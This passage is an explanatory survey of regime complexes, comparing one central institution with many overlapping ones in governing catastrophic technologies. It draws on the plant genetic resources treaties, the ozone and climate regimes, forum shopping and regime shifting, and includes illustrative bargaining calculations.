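# One institution or many: regime complexes, fragmentation and centralization in governing catastrophic technologies

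## What a regime complex is and why the question of one institution or many arises

States can govern a dangerous technology through one central institution or through several that overlap. The choice has drawn particular attention for catastrophic technologies, meaning those that could cause global harm through misuse, accident or uncontrolled spread. Examples include engineered organisms, deliberate cooling of the planet and advanced artificial intelligence, which scholars compare with the older cases of nuclear and chemical weapons. Scholars of international relations and researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse without recovery) disagree about which arrangement works better.

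The question arises, for example, with an engineered microbe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop it as a weapon. The Biosafety Protocol, adopted under the 1992 UN Convention on Biological Diversity, covers trade in engineered organisms. The general rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) limit how far a country may discriminate against such goods at its border, and another WTO agreement obliges members to grant patents on microorganisms. Each agreement has its own meetings, with different officials attending. None of the four set up an international body to decide whether a laboratory should make the microbe or to inspect the laboratory.

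Someone who finds this unsatisfactory can propose a single organization for engineered organisms. Someone else will answer that the existing agreements are not going away, so the new organization would only add to them. Much of the argument about catastrophic technologies follows this pattern. The research behind it began with a less dangerous subject, the ownership of seeds.

### Regimes, organizations and degrees of centralization

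Stephen Krasner defined a regime in 1982 as the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures on which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance* (Orsini, 2023) starts from this definition. In trade, for instance, a principle is that open markets make countries richer, a norm is that a country should treat its trading partners alike, a rule is the ceiling on a particular tariff, and the decision procedures include the panels that settle disputes. Together, these let a government predict roughly what other governments will do. A treaty that everyone signs but nobody expects anyone to follow would not amount to a regime.

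An international organization is narrower than a regime. It is a body with members, a staff and a budget, such as the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Some regimes have their own organization to run them, some share one and some have none. "Institution" is a loose word for both regimes and organizations. In *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, a review of about fifteen years of research, Alter and Raustiala (2018) count more than 2,400 intergovernmental organizations and hundreds of thousands of international agreements. The figure for organizations dates from 2003 and includes subsidiary bodies.

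Fragmentation is the degree to which institutions that differ in scope, membership and rules share the governance of an issue. Centralization is the degree to which that governance falls under a single umbrella institution. Few real cases are completely fragmented or completely centralized. Protection of the ozone layer is close to completely centralized, since one agreement, the Montreal Protocol, contains most of the rules on ozone-destroying chemicals. Orsini describes several stages between fragmentation and centralization. The first is "atomization", where the institutions have no precise structure. Competition and a division of labour follow, and then integration, which is not always reached.

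### The treaties on seeds

The idea of a regime complex comes from a dispute over who owns plants. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor defined it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Different sets of participants created these institutions through separate agreements made in different places, and some of their rules overlap. When two rules conflict, governments have no agreed ranking for deciding which to follow. Each separate regime within the complex is called an elemental regime. "Complex" is used here as in "a complex of buildings", though Orsini notes that readers commonly mistake it for "complicated".

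Plant genetic resources include seed varieties, plant extracts and genetic codes. Raustiala and Victor separate "raw" resources, such as a wild flower with an undiscovered useful gene, from the "worked" resources that breeders and laboratories make from them. For most of history, both were free to anyone who collected them. This changed from the 1970s, as genetic engineering made plant material far more valuable. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium, and American firms then wanted the same protection abroad. Developing countries, often rich in wild plants, first demanded that both kinds of resource stay free. Later, once they expected to profit, they claimed ownership of what grew on their territory.

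No single conference ever took up the matter as a whole. Raustiala and Victor found the international rules in five elemental regimes.

| Elemental regime | What it contributed | Who dominated it |
|---|---|---|
| UPOV, the convention on new plant varieties (1961, with later versions of 1978 and 1991) | Rights for breeders over the varieties they develop | Plant breeders |
| FAO | A non-binding Undertaking of 1983 and, two decades later, a treaty | Agriculture ministries |
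| CGIAR, a network of crop research centres | Gene banks with samples open to all | Crop researchers |
| TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property | Minimum standards for patents and similar rights | Trade negotiators and patent lawyers |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD, 1992) | State control over genetic resources, and a duty to share the profits from them | Environment ministries |

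The CBD and the WTO have broadly the same member states, but their rules favor different policies. This is because, as the last column shows, a government's environment ministry agreed to the CBD's rules and its trade ministry agreed to the WTO's.

The earliest conflict was between UPOV and the FAO. UPOV requires its members to recognise breeders' rights, which let a company stop others from copying its variety. In 1983 developing countries used their influence in the FAO to pass the Undertaking, which declared all plant genetic resources, including finished varieties, a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. No country could comply with both. Eight industrialized countries entered formal reservations. In 1989 the FAO added an annex with an "agreed interpretation" loose enough that most of the hesitant countries joined, though the United States, Canada and Japan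 stayed out. Two years later a second annex subjected the common heritage to the sovereignty of states. This nearly reversed the original text, because developing countries had by then changed their minds about ownership.

In Raustiala and Victor's general account, rules conflict because negotiators in each forum keep to their own timetable and cannot reopen everything that other forums have settled. Most of these conflicts arise at what they call the "joints" between elemental regimes. When negotiators foresee a conflict, they choose wording broad enough to allow several readings. Article 27.3(b) of TRIPS, for example, requires members to protect plant varieties either by patents or by an "effective" system of their own design, but the drafters left it vague what such a system should contain. Officials then apply the loose rule at home, and whatever works in practice guides the next round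 of formal rule-making. If nothing works, the contradiction becomes the subject of a new negotiation. Governments sometimes create a contradiction on purpose to bring about such a negotiation.

CGIAR kept its gene banks open to everyone, while the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gave each state control over access to its plants. CGIAR first looked to the easiest options, ignoring the new rule or keeping samples from before 1992 apart from later ones. Ignoring the rule infuriated developing countries, and separating the samples was expensive and nearly impossible in practice, since a modern crop variety descends from dozens of strains. After about a decade, governments wrote a new treaty under the UN Food and Agriculture Organization that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool. Anyone who commercializes a product that incorporates material from the pool must pay a share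 of the profits into a conservation fund.

Negotiators on the ozone layer, by contrast, began with no international rules on the chemicals they wanted to control. They could strike a bargain that reflected what the parties wanted and were able to get, and write it down with precise timetables. They worried that the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions might breach existing trade rules, but avoided this by drafting the sanctions narrowly. The negotiators on seeds could not do the same, because other regimes covered what they were trying to regulate.

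Deadlines also pushed delegates to agree. The trade round that produced TRIPS and the conference that produced the CBD had public closing dates and long agendas. Nobody wanted to hold up either negotiation over seeds, so the delegates agreed on something and left the details for later. The FAO's narrower forum faced less pressure to agree, and when interests clashed it was largely idle until the main parties had worked out a solution.

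Practice does not always resolve conflicts between rules. The drafters of TRIPS had planned a review of Article 27.3(b), but by the end of 2003, years behind schedule, it had barely begun. Alter and Meunier (2007), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, suggest that governments clarify the rules when they want similar things but block clarification when they don't, because ambiguity lets each of them follow the reading it prefers. The seed case seems to fit. Breeders earned little from staple crops, so they lost little by sharing them in a common pool, but patents on engineered plants promised a great deal of money, and the rules on those remained ambiguous.

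All this rests on one case, which Raustiala and Victor call unusually intricate and which they used as much to illustrate their conjectures as to test them. Other scholars have since mapped regime complexes for refugees, forests, fisheries, energy and climate change, so there is little doubt that such clusters exist, but how much they matter is less certain. Alter and Raustiala concede that researchers have mapped many regime complexes but have done much less to show how these change what governments do.

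### The dispute over hierarchy

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should require the absence of a ranking among regimes. Orsini, Morin and Young (2013), in *Regime complexes*, replaced this requirement with interaction, calling non-hierarchy "an ambiguous and unnecessary feature of the former definition". They define a regime complex as a network of at least three international regimes that deal with a common subject, have overlapping memberships and interact in ways that people recognise as potentially problematic, whether or not anyone manages the problem well. Orsini's later chapter clarifies the reasoning by treating a regime complex as a structure that is more than the sum of its parts, so that a change in one regime can shift all the others. The way to find such a structure is to look for the connections between regimes.

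Alter and Raustiala restored the old condition, the lack of an agreed way to decide which rule prevails, and made it the defining feature of a regime complex. They require only two institutions, and these need not interact, since institutions that claim authority over the same matter will collide eventually. Within a country, a court, legislature or election can usually settle a conflict between rules, but between countries a decision made in one forum can still be revised in another. Governments plan for this, for example by taking an issue to whichever forum is likely to favour them.

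International law does have some rankings, but Alter and Raustiala argue that they conflict with one another. Article 103 of the UN Charter places the Charter above other treaties. The doctrine of *jus cogens* holds that a few principles, such as the ban on genocide, override everything else. The European Union's Court of Justice insists that EU law and human rights obligations prevail over international law that conflicts with them. These claims clashed in the *Kadi* case, in which the EU court struck down a European measure that froze a man's assets based on a UN Security Council listing.

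Lawyers also have rules of thumb, for instance that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one and a specific rule over a general one. Raustiala and Victor find these too vague to settle the difficult conflicts. Alter and Meunier think such rules of thumb can resolve unintended clashes but fail when states fundamentally disagree about which rule they want.

Both definitions are harder to apply when one body dominates a cluster without being legally superior, as the WTO does among the seed treaties. The WTO was backed by stronger ministries, had a new procedure for enforcing its rulings, and could offer market access in exchange for stricter patent laws. The CBD has equal legal standing but was backed by environment ministries with little influence. The seed treaties still meet Orsini and colleagues' definition of a regime complex, because they involve more than three regimes with overlapping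 members and recognised friction. They would meet it even if states made the WTO formally supreme.

The cluster is also a regime complex on Alter and Raustiala's definition, because it has no hierarchy, but that could change. They tie hierarchy to authority, meaning a right to rule that is either legal or accepted by others as legitimate. Such acceptance can grow without any change to a treaty. Pratt's *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* examines something similar, institutional deference, in which one international organization accepts another's exercise of authority. Member states can use deference to reduce conflict between rules and divide up the work. If the CBD's members regularly deferred to the WTO, there would be a ranking in practice but not in law, and it is hard to tell from Alter and Raustiala's definition when the cluster would stop being a regime complex.

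The Biosafety Protocol shows how unclear it can be which rules take precedence. The delegates who wrote it knew that its limits on trade in engineered organisms might conflict with WTO rules, and they bargained intensely over a savings clause, a provision meant to leave the WTO's rules intact if the two conflicted. Governments would hardly have fought so hard over this apparent deference to the WTO if they had all accepted beforehand that its rules came first. When Raustiala and Victor wrote, lawyers were still debating whether such clauses have any effect.

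The condition that institutions have no agreed ranking is worth keeping when comparing one institution with many. Without it, the term "regime complex" would cover both a hierarchy of agreements under one supreme body and a scattered set of rival treaties, making the comparison awkward to state. Orsini and colleagues are right that the condition is ambiguous, though, because authority among institutions comes in degrees. A dominant institution may perform some of the functions of a central one even if nobody voted to make it central.

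### Networks, legal orders and mere fragmentation

A regime complex is easy to confuse with a transgovernmental network, which links domestic officials: regulators, say, who swap information, compare methods and sometimes help one another with enforcement. These officials have authority at home. As a group they generally claim none internationally, so their network rarely has rivals in the way that a treaty body does. A network of this kind can form one strand of a regime complex. (Orsini and colleagues also use the word "network" in their definition, but they mean the links between regimes.)

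A transnational legal order is usually broader than a regime complex. It includes all the norms, people and organizations, private ones included, that shape how lawyers and others understand and practise law across borders. Alter and Raustiala distinguish the two by public authority. They see a regime complex as ultimately a public international entity, made up largely of formal legal institutions, so the public can expect some political accountability from it. The distinction is not sharp, because their own example, the institutions that deal with AIDS, includes the Gates Foundation, a private charity.

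Some scholars avoid the term "regime complex" and speak of institutional fragmentation instead. According to Orsini, they think it is too early to identify definite structures around particular topics, and that governments and international organizations are often unaware that they belong to such a structure. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also matters for reform, because a government that does not know it is acting inside a cluster of institutions will not do much to coordinate it.

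### Where regime complexes come from

Alter and Raustiala name seven causes of regime complexes, and some of these would operate even if every government wanted a single institution. One is density. Tens of thousands of agreements and institutions already exist, so a new rule on almost anything overlaps with an existing one. Another is accretion. Founding an institution is often easier than reforming or closing one, because existing bodies have staffs and entrenched interests that resist change. When governments wanted a more flexible way to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, with more room for the private sector, they created a separate Global Fund and left the World Health Organization in place. They also list modernity, by which they mean that modern societies keep producing specialised problems, such as cyber security, that call for specialised bodies.

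The other causes involve deliberate choices. Institutions tend to preserve the balance of power that existed when they were founded. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, for example, still give special roles to the United States and its European allies. A rising power may find it easier to create a new institution, as China did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A powerful state may also move an issue away from rules it once supported, after an election or a new calculation of interest changes its preferences. Firms, campaigners and others who feel unheard look for a forum of their own. Finally, states may prefer regional bodies with local staff, even where a global one exists. The Malabo Protocol, for instance, would let an African court try international crimes that the International Criminal Court can also try.

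The second group is the greater obstacle to a central institution. Determined governments could in principle overcome inertia and crowding, but some of the states that would have to build the central body gain from having alternatives. Some like the ambiguity, and some can block change and prefer the rules and voting procedures they already have.

Alter and Raustiala allow that an "encompassing institution", one that would address every dimension of a problem, might be more efficient and effective than a regime complex. But they doubt it would long remain the only institution governing that problem. They argue that new institutions "will almost inevitably overlap with preexisting elemental regimes" because problems have no natural borders. An institution for engineered organisms, for example, would cover matters that trade, health, farming and patent bodies already govern, and those bodies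 would keep their mandates unless someone took them away.

The closest thing to a counterexample, which Alter and Raustiala raise themselves, is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Long and difficult negotiations produced a comprehensive set of rules, but the convention left gaps over fish stocks and territorial claims. Other arrangements play a part there, including the whaling convention and a separate accord on fish that move between national waters and the high seas. The negotiators could also build on existing law, much of which had developed over centuries and was fairly stable. Negotiators dealing with a new technology and unsettled science would have no such foundation.

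Their claim is about overlap, though, and overlap is compatible with a good deal of centralization. When governments founded the WTO, they folded the earlier trade agreements into it, so within trade it did much of what advocates of a central institution want. But where trade met other issues, its rules overlapped with those of the CBD, the FAO and the Biosafety Protocol, and there was no agreed order of precedence among them. A central body for engineered organisms or AI would probably have similar authority over the core of its issue, and long disputes with existing institutions where their responsibilities overlapped.

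## When many institutions coordinate themselves and when they collide

Overlapping institutions with no agreed ranking do not always conflict. The seed regimes clashed for decades, while the ozone agreements work almost as one system. Climate governance falls between the two. Many agreements and clubs of governments operate side by side, with some friction and some useful links. The need for a central institution depends partly on how often separate institutions can coordinate themselves, and on what makes that happen.

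### Three kinds of fragmentation

Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, classify governance arrangements by how fragmented they are. They judge this by the ties between institutions, the conflicts between core norms, and whether the important governments support the same institutions. Full unity is rare, and even the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties when they wrote, lacked the United States and Somalia.

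| | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties between institutions | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | Core institutions, with others loosely tied to them | Separate institutions, largely unrelated |
| Core norms | Integrated | Not in conflict | In conflict |
| Support | All relevant governments and other actors back the same institutions | Some stay outside the main institutions but cooperate with them | Major actors back different institutions |
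| Example | Ozone layer | Climate change | Plant genetic resources |

The ozone agreements count as fragmented because governments extended the Montreal Protocol of 1987 through four amendments, each needing its own ratification. A government that had not ratified an amendment could not take part in decisions under it. Biermann and colleagues compare the agreements to five concentric circles, with the most parties to the original protocol and fewer to each amendment. But the protocol and its parent convention governed the amendments in every important respect, and no significant institution worked on ozone outside them.

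The United States joined the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialized countries. This did not lead to open conflict, because the two agreements shared basic principles and the United States stayed in the wider talks. Open conflict did arise over seeds, where the CBD and the WTO's patent agreement took opposite positions and governments then kept signing further agreements to strengthen one side or the other. In some of these, the United States and the European Union got developing countries to accept stricter patent rules than the WTO's.

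One issue can show all three kinds at once. The climate convention is close to synergistic, but in 2005 the United States and five other countries founded the Asia-Pacific Partnership, which dropped the UN's distinction between industrialized and developing countries. Two years later the European Union threatened to boycott a separate American-led forum of large economies unless the UN talks in Bali produced a result. Governments that knew the UN regime well created these alternatives because of it.

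Biermann and colleagues find both benefits and drawbacks in cooperative fragmentation, consider synergistic fragmentation a realistic second best to full unity, and see no convincing argument for conflictive fragmentation. The last conclusion is nearly true by definition, since conflicting norms are part of what makes a case conflictive. The classification describes the state of an arrangement at a given time, but is less useful for predicting whether a new one will become synergistic, cooperative or conflictive.

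### The case for a loose climate complex

David Victor, who helped coin the term "regime complex" in the seed study, later co-wrote a defense of one. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor 2011) argues that efforts to build a comprehensive climate regime are unlikely to succeed, and that a loose set of narrower regimes can have advantages over any comprehensive one that governments would accept.

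Keohane and Victor explain their reasoning most clearly in an earlier draft of the same title (2010). Powerful states build a single strong institution when nearly all of them want similar things across a whole issue. On climate, their interests diverge, and the issue contains several different problems, such as paying for emissions cuts in poor countries, protecting forests and developing new technology. Any treaty that covers all of these will probably require little of most countries. It will also be hard to change, because an institution with a monopoly attracts all the diplomatic effort and its supporters treat rivals as distractions.

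The draft's main example is the Clean Development Mechanism, a Kyoto Protocol scheme that issued credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the credits or more did not represent real cuts. The UN process had great trouble repairing the scheme, partly because of strong pressure for more credits rather than better ones. Kazakhstan, meanwhile, had tried for over a decade to join the countries with emission limits so that it could trade in carbon, but the protocol's procedures had kept it out.

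They argue that a loose complex is more flexible across issues, because each problem or group of willing countries can have its own rules. Countries with strict emissions limits could set tougher standards for foreign credits and open their carbon markets to anyone who met them. They could also charge a tariff on goods from countries without limits, which developing countries would veto in a universal negotiation. A loose complex is also more adaptable over time, because one part can change without waiting for the rest. When nobody knows which policy works, governments can try several and keep the better ones.

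Keohane and Victor do not think that any loose complex will do. Its parts may block each other, and governments may look for the weakest rules on offer. The draft gives six criteria for judging one:

- Coherence: the parts are compatible and reinforce each other.
- Accountability: governments, campaigners and the public can hold the institutions to standards and impose sanctions if they fall short.
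- Effectiveness: the rules are appropriate and members comply with them reasonably well.
- Determinacy: the rules are clear enough for firms to plan long-term investments.
- Sustainability: only a large shock would destroy the arrangement or change it fundamentally.
- Epistemic quality: the rules are consistent with the science, those who manage them are accountable, and the institutions can revise them.

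By their own assessment, the climate complex of 1997 to 2008 did poorly on all six criteria. They reasonably blame the Kyoto institutions that dominated it, but this still means that their best-studied example of a complex failed their test. Some of the criteria also conflict with the advantages they claim for complexes. If rules change quickly as evidence comes in, firms have more trouble planning a power station around them.

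The main question is what counts as feasible. Keohane and Victor concede that a comprehensive regime would probably be superior if it were legitimate, adaptive and effective, but they object to comparing real complexes with ideal treaties. Comparing ideal complexes with real treaties would be just as unfair, and a well-coordinated complex may be nearly as hard to get as a good treaty. In their 2011 article, Keohane and Victor see little reason for optimism that the emerging complex will cut emissions fast enough to keep warming below two degrees.

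### Polycentric governance

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist known for her work on how communities manage shared forests, fisheries and water, reached a similar position in 2010 by looking at local action. Conventional theory predicted that few people would make costly cuts in emissions for the common good unless an outside authority set duties, checked compliance and punished cheats. Ostrom observed that cities, firms and households were making some cuts anyway, which she attributed partly to local benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. She recommended pursuing a global treaty alongside polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres act independently but adjust to one another.

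Her case depends on many governments and communities trying different policies, comparing the results and copying what works. This requires that someone measures the results, that a policy that succeeded in one place suits another, and that a failed trial leaves everyone able to try again. There is some evidence that international institutions learn from each other in this way. In the late 1990s the World Bank set up a fund for early projects of the kind that the Clean Development Mechanism would later credit. Keohane and Victor think this experience sped up the design of the mechanism's rules and probably improved later projects, though evidently not enough to make most of the credits sound.

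Ostrom's other premise is that people cooperate more when they trust each other, which means they can see what others are doing and expect them to reciprocate. This is easier in small groups, but it can work between states too. The few countries that hunted fur seals in the North Pacific found it fairly easy to monitor each other, enforce their treaty and keep others out. On climate, however, Keohane and Victor found very few institutions built through reciprocity and repeated small steps.

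The terms researchers use can obscure whether institutions actually coordinate or collide. Papin (2020), in *Institutional complexity is complexity with an adjective*, observes that researchers who study "fragmentation" tend to worry about conflict, while "polycentricity" is popular with those who want to stress the benefits of decentralization. Both groups may be looking at the same institutions. Fariborz Zelli, in *Institutional Fragmentation*, argues that the debate over centralized and polycentric arrangements mixes analysis with preference, and that this may have held back better theory. Anyone who calls a cluster of institutions polycentric is claiming that its members adjust to one another, and needs evidence for that claim.

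### How order can emerge without a superior

Overlap between institutions causes two main problems, according to Pratt's *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes* (2015). One is regulatory arbitrage, where somebody exploits inconsistent rules. The other is duplication, where several organizations do the same work. Researchers have described four ways organizations might reduce these problems without a higher authority.

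The first is competition. Organizations with overlapping mandates depend on the same governments for money, attention and authority. Members have little reason to keep supporting a body that duplicates a stronger rival's work, so its staff may look for a task the rival neglects. Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude, whom Alter and Raustiala quote, argue that such competition can lead to turf battles but can also settle into a stable division of labour. The seed regimes arguably moved towards such a division when the FAO took on the common pool for staple crops and left patents to the WTO.

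Organizations can also defer to one another's authority. In 2002, the members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum said they were carrying out the counterterrorism measures in UN Security Council resolutions. Pratt looked for such deference in more than 2,000 policy documents from 16 organizations that deal with terrorism, ten that deal with intellectual property and six that monitor elections. Deference was fairly rare. In an average year, about 6 percent of an organization's documents deferred to any given other organization. But organizations that deferred to each other were more likely to concentrate their rule-making on separate parts of the issue.

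Organizations with weaker members tended to defer to those with more powerful members, and this pattern held in all three statistical models in Pratt's corrected results. Pratt also expected deference between organizations with complementary strengths, where one has technical expertise and the other can issue binding rules, and this link was statistically significant in two of the three models. The resulting division of labour may well be efficient, but it also reflects the power of each organization's member governments.

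Pooling is a closer form of cooperation, in which organizations combine money and expertise. Development banks do it when they finance a project together. Such deals multiplied in the mid-2000s, and by 2018 nearly every pair of international lenders with overlapping work had made at least one. In *Pool or Duel?*, Clark (2021) draws on interviews with senior officials to argue that organizations are more likely to pool than compete when the states that lead them are geopolitically aligned. Staff often negotiate the deals with little supervision, but they still design them to suit those states.

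The last mechanism is orchestration, in which a body that cannot give others orders uses incentives and support to recruit them and steer them towards a goal. In *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Kenneth Abbott proposes this for the many cross-border climate schemes outside the UN treaties. He expects a stronger set of schemes to also put pressure on reluctant governments, through advocacy and examples of what is possible.

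But orchestration requires a body with enough money or standing to lead it, and that body is already a partial centre. Even Keohane and Victor, in the best-known defence of a loose regime complex, would give the UNFCCC a similar role, keeping a universal institution for the tasks that need everyone. It would set standards for reporting emissions, host broad negotiations and ask technical bodies for assessments. Smaller groups whose members had made deeper commitments would still handle enforcement and settle disputes.

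### Gaps, accountability and the market assumption

All four mechanisms work best on tasks that some organization already wants, and help much less with tasks that none has claimed. Even if the four agreements that bear on an engineered microbe deferred to one another on every point, there would still be no international inspector in the laboratory. Sometimes an outsider takes on such a task. The Kyoto Protocol required no emission cuts from aviation, and the European Union later included aviation in its own carbon market. But the EU could legislate for a large market, and few international organizations have comparable power.

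Accountability also becomes harder to trace as institutions multiply. Under a single treaty, governments and campaigners know where to take complaints. *Accountability Challenges in the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change* describes accountability moving from the UN climate convention to a more complex network. The amount of data is growing quickly, but reporting on what the schemes in this network have achieved is still a problem, and researchers know little about which sanctions are available or useful when a scheme fails.

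Small and poor countries also object that a club can leave them out, whereas in a universal forum they can vote and bargain as a bloc. The Asia-Pacific Partnership and several similar technology initiatives included leading developing countries but excluded the least developed, many of which are among those most affected by climate change. Biermann and colleagues argue that an arrangement much of the world considers unfair will also be less effective, because fewer governments will accept its results. Defenders of clubs can reply that the alternative may be a universal agreement that achieves little for anyone, but the excluded countries would still have no say in what the club decides.

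A more general objection is that competition between institutions may not produce a good division of tasks in the way a market is supposed to produce a good allocation of goods. Markets reward what customers want, and the customers of international institutions are mostly governments and firms, which may prefer lenient rules. For example, a buyer of carbon credits who only needs to meet a quota has little reason to care whether a cheap credit represents a real cut in emissions. Keohane and Victor recognize this danger and suggest making buyers liable for bad credits. That could work, but somebody has to impose the liability, and competition between rule-makers will not necessarily lead anyone to do so.

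Biermann and colleagues report only limited empirical support for a "race to the bottom" in environmental standards, though they expect the temptation to grow as policies become stricter and more expensive. In his later book, *Cooperative Complexity*, Clark argues that cooperation between economic organizations is politically efficient but not necessarily economically efficient. A project that two lenders fund jointly can suit the governments behind them and still be a poor use of the money.

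### What quantitative studies can show

The quantitative work mostly measures how organizations behave towards each other. Pratt's documents record which organization accepted whose authority and which topics each wrote about, but not whether terrorists found it harder to raise money or elections became fairer. Similarly, counts of jointly financed projects show that lenders worked together, but not whether this improved the roads and power stations.

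It is also difficult to infer cause from an association between deference and specialisation. Deference might lead two organizations to specialise, but organizations that already specialise have less to lose by deferring. The governments that belong to both may also have wanted a division of labour from the start and told their delegates to arrange it.

Comparing outcomes across issues could also mislead. If Keohane and Victor are right, governments build a single strong regime where their interests already agree and end up with a complex where they don't. Issues governed by a complex would then have worse outcomes on average even if the complex did no harm. One dominant treaty protects the ozone layer and has a good record, but cheap substitutes were also available for the chemicals that did the damage. A fair test would need similar problems governed by different arrangements, or institutions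 that changed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem, and both are rare in international politics.

Economic models avoid this by simulating both arrangements. Biermann and colleagues cite studies which found that stabilising greenhouse gases at low levels costs more under a fragmented regime, because fewer countries take part and each must make deeper cuts. Treating the difference as the cost of fragmentation assumes that governments could have agreed on a universal regime, and Keohane and Victor argue that they could not have.

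By 2023 researchers had begun to compare regime complexes in education, nuclear arms control, cyberspace and crisis lending by how far organizations accept one another's authority and how much their tasks differ. This improves on counting institutions, but the link between a complex's structure and its results is still tentative. In a later chapter, *Governance Fragmentation*, Biermann, van Driel and colleagues say only that the degree of fragmentation might influence how well an arrangement performs.

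### The conditions for self-coordination

The clearest condition for coordination is that the governments behind the organizations get along. The World Bank and China are a useful test because the United States has great influence in the Bank and both sides have practical reasons to work together. Clark (2022), in *Will Cooperation Between the World Bank and China Last?*, suggests that pooling resources may stop borrowers from taking their business to China and may let the United States monitor Chinese projects from within. But several of the Bank's staff told him they doubted the cooperation would last, citing wide differences between the American and Chinese models of development. Clark adds that tension between the two governments could also affect lending.

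It also helps if the organizations offer different things. Pratt (2019) uses a formal model and a comparison of development finance and election monitoring to show that a regime complex can lead to more policy change when institutions with more demanding rules are also worth more to their members. Governments then have a reason to accept the stricter institution, which they lose if a lenient one offers the same money or endorsement. In election monitoring, for example, a government that expects criticism from a strict observer would do better to invite a friendlier one if donors and voters treat the two reports as equal.

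The organizations need compatible aims as well. Two lenders that both want a dam built can negotiate who pays for what, but the CBD and the WTO's patent agreement conflicted over who should own the plants, and dividing up tasks could not resolve that. Organizations in such a dispute may still exchange information or send observers to each other's meetings, but their members have good reason to keep both and use whichever suits them.

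## Forum shopping and regime shifting

A government that belongs to several institutions can use them in at least four ways. The simplest is forum shopping, in which the government, without changing the rules, takes a particular case to whichever institution seems most likely to give it the result it wants. Judith Kelley, in the collection of papers that Alter and Meunier introduced, describes governments that sought out the election observers they expected to be most lenient, then used the differences between the observers' reports to justify suspect elections.

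Regime shifting is more ambitious because it moves rule-making to another institution to change the rules. Alexander Betts, in the same collection, gives the example of European states that wanted to receive fewer refugees. They set up separate talks on migration and on people displaced within their own countries. In those talks, they arranged to keep potential refugees from reaching their territory. The talks also gave them a vocabulary for treating someone fleeing persecution as an economic migrant. Refugee law protected fewer people as a result, although its text did not change.

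A dissatisfied government can also build a rival to an institution or threaten to leave it. In 2014, Julia Morse and Robert Keohane used the term "contested multilateralism" for any coalition's use of one multilateral institution to challenge the rules or mission of another. The term includes both regime shifting and the creation of rivals. Germany, for example, led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because the agency's supporters thought the older International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power.

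Finally, a government can deliberately create a contradiction between rules, which Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency. It gets a second institution to adopt a rule that conflicts with the first institution's rule, and can then choose which to follow. The FAO's 1983 Undertaking on seeds, which conflicted with UPOV's rules on breeders' rights, fits this description.

Forum shopping, regime shifting and strategic inconsistency often occur together. Alter and Meunier note that a government trying to shift a regime may also use the other two. Regime shifting differs from forum shopping in that it aims for a new set of rules rather than a favourable decision in one case.

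### What an alternative forum is worth

An alternative forum can change a bargain even if nobody uses it. Suppose two states, A and B, will share a gain of 100 if they agree on a common rule and get nothing if they don't. If they bargain as equals, they get 50 each. Now suppose they could fall back on a rival forum worth 30 to A and 10 to B. Neither will accept less than its fallback, which leaves a surplus of 60 to bargain over. If they divide the surplus equally, each gets 30 on top of its fallback, so A ends up with 60 and B with 40.

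The table adds two variations. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Situation | A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Rival forum that suits A better | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Rival forum that suits both equally | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Rival forum for A, and A can punish B if talks fail | 30 | −20 | 90 | 75 | 25 |

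In every row, A gets 50 plus half the difference between the two fallbacks. A rival forum that both sides value equally therefore doesn't change what either side gets, and A can gain as much by making B's fallback worse as by improving its own.

The calculation assumes that each side knows the other's fallback and that the total stays at 100. In practice, B may suspect a bluff, and two institutions with half the members each may achieve less than one with all of them. If the fallbacks add up to more than 100, no bargain in the original forum can satisfy both states.

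A government choosing a forum may also think about later cases. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch 2007) examines countries that could take a trade complaint to either the WTO or a regional body. Busch argues that a complainant considers where the resulting precedent will be most useful, as well as where it is likely to win. A WTO precedent affects the complainant's dealings with every member, while a regional one affects only a few partners. The WTO precedent can therefore help in more future complaints, but more countries can also use it against the complainant. Some complainants would rather set no precedent and may not file at all.

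Suppose that winning a case is worth 20 to a country in either forum. A WTO precedent would help it win later cases worth 15, but would also expose its own trade barriers to complaints that would cause it losses of 25. Winning at the WTO is therefore worth only 10 overall. If a regional precedent has neither effect, the country should file regionally, even if the WTO's judges are slightly more sympathetic.

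Busch applies the argument to disputes over brooms and magazines. Mexico challenged American restrictions on its brooms before a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), though *Choice of Jurisdiction in International Trade Disputes* concludes that the WTO might also have heard the case. The United States challenged Canada's treatment of American magazines at the WTO. A win there could help it against any other WTO member that protected its own publishers, whereas a NAFTA ruling would have concerned only Canada and Mexico.

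The same reasoning probably applies outside trade. A government that wants international inspectors to visit a rival's laboratory has to consider that the precedent could open its own laboratories to them. It may prefer to raise its suspicions in private talks, even if a formal complaint would succeed.

### How patents moved into trade law

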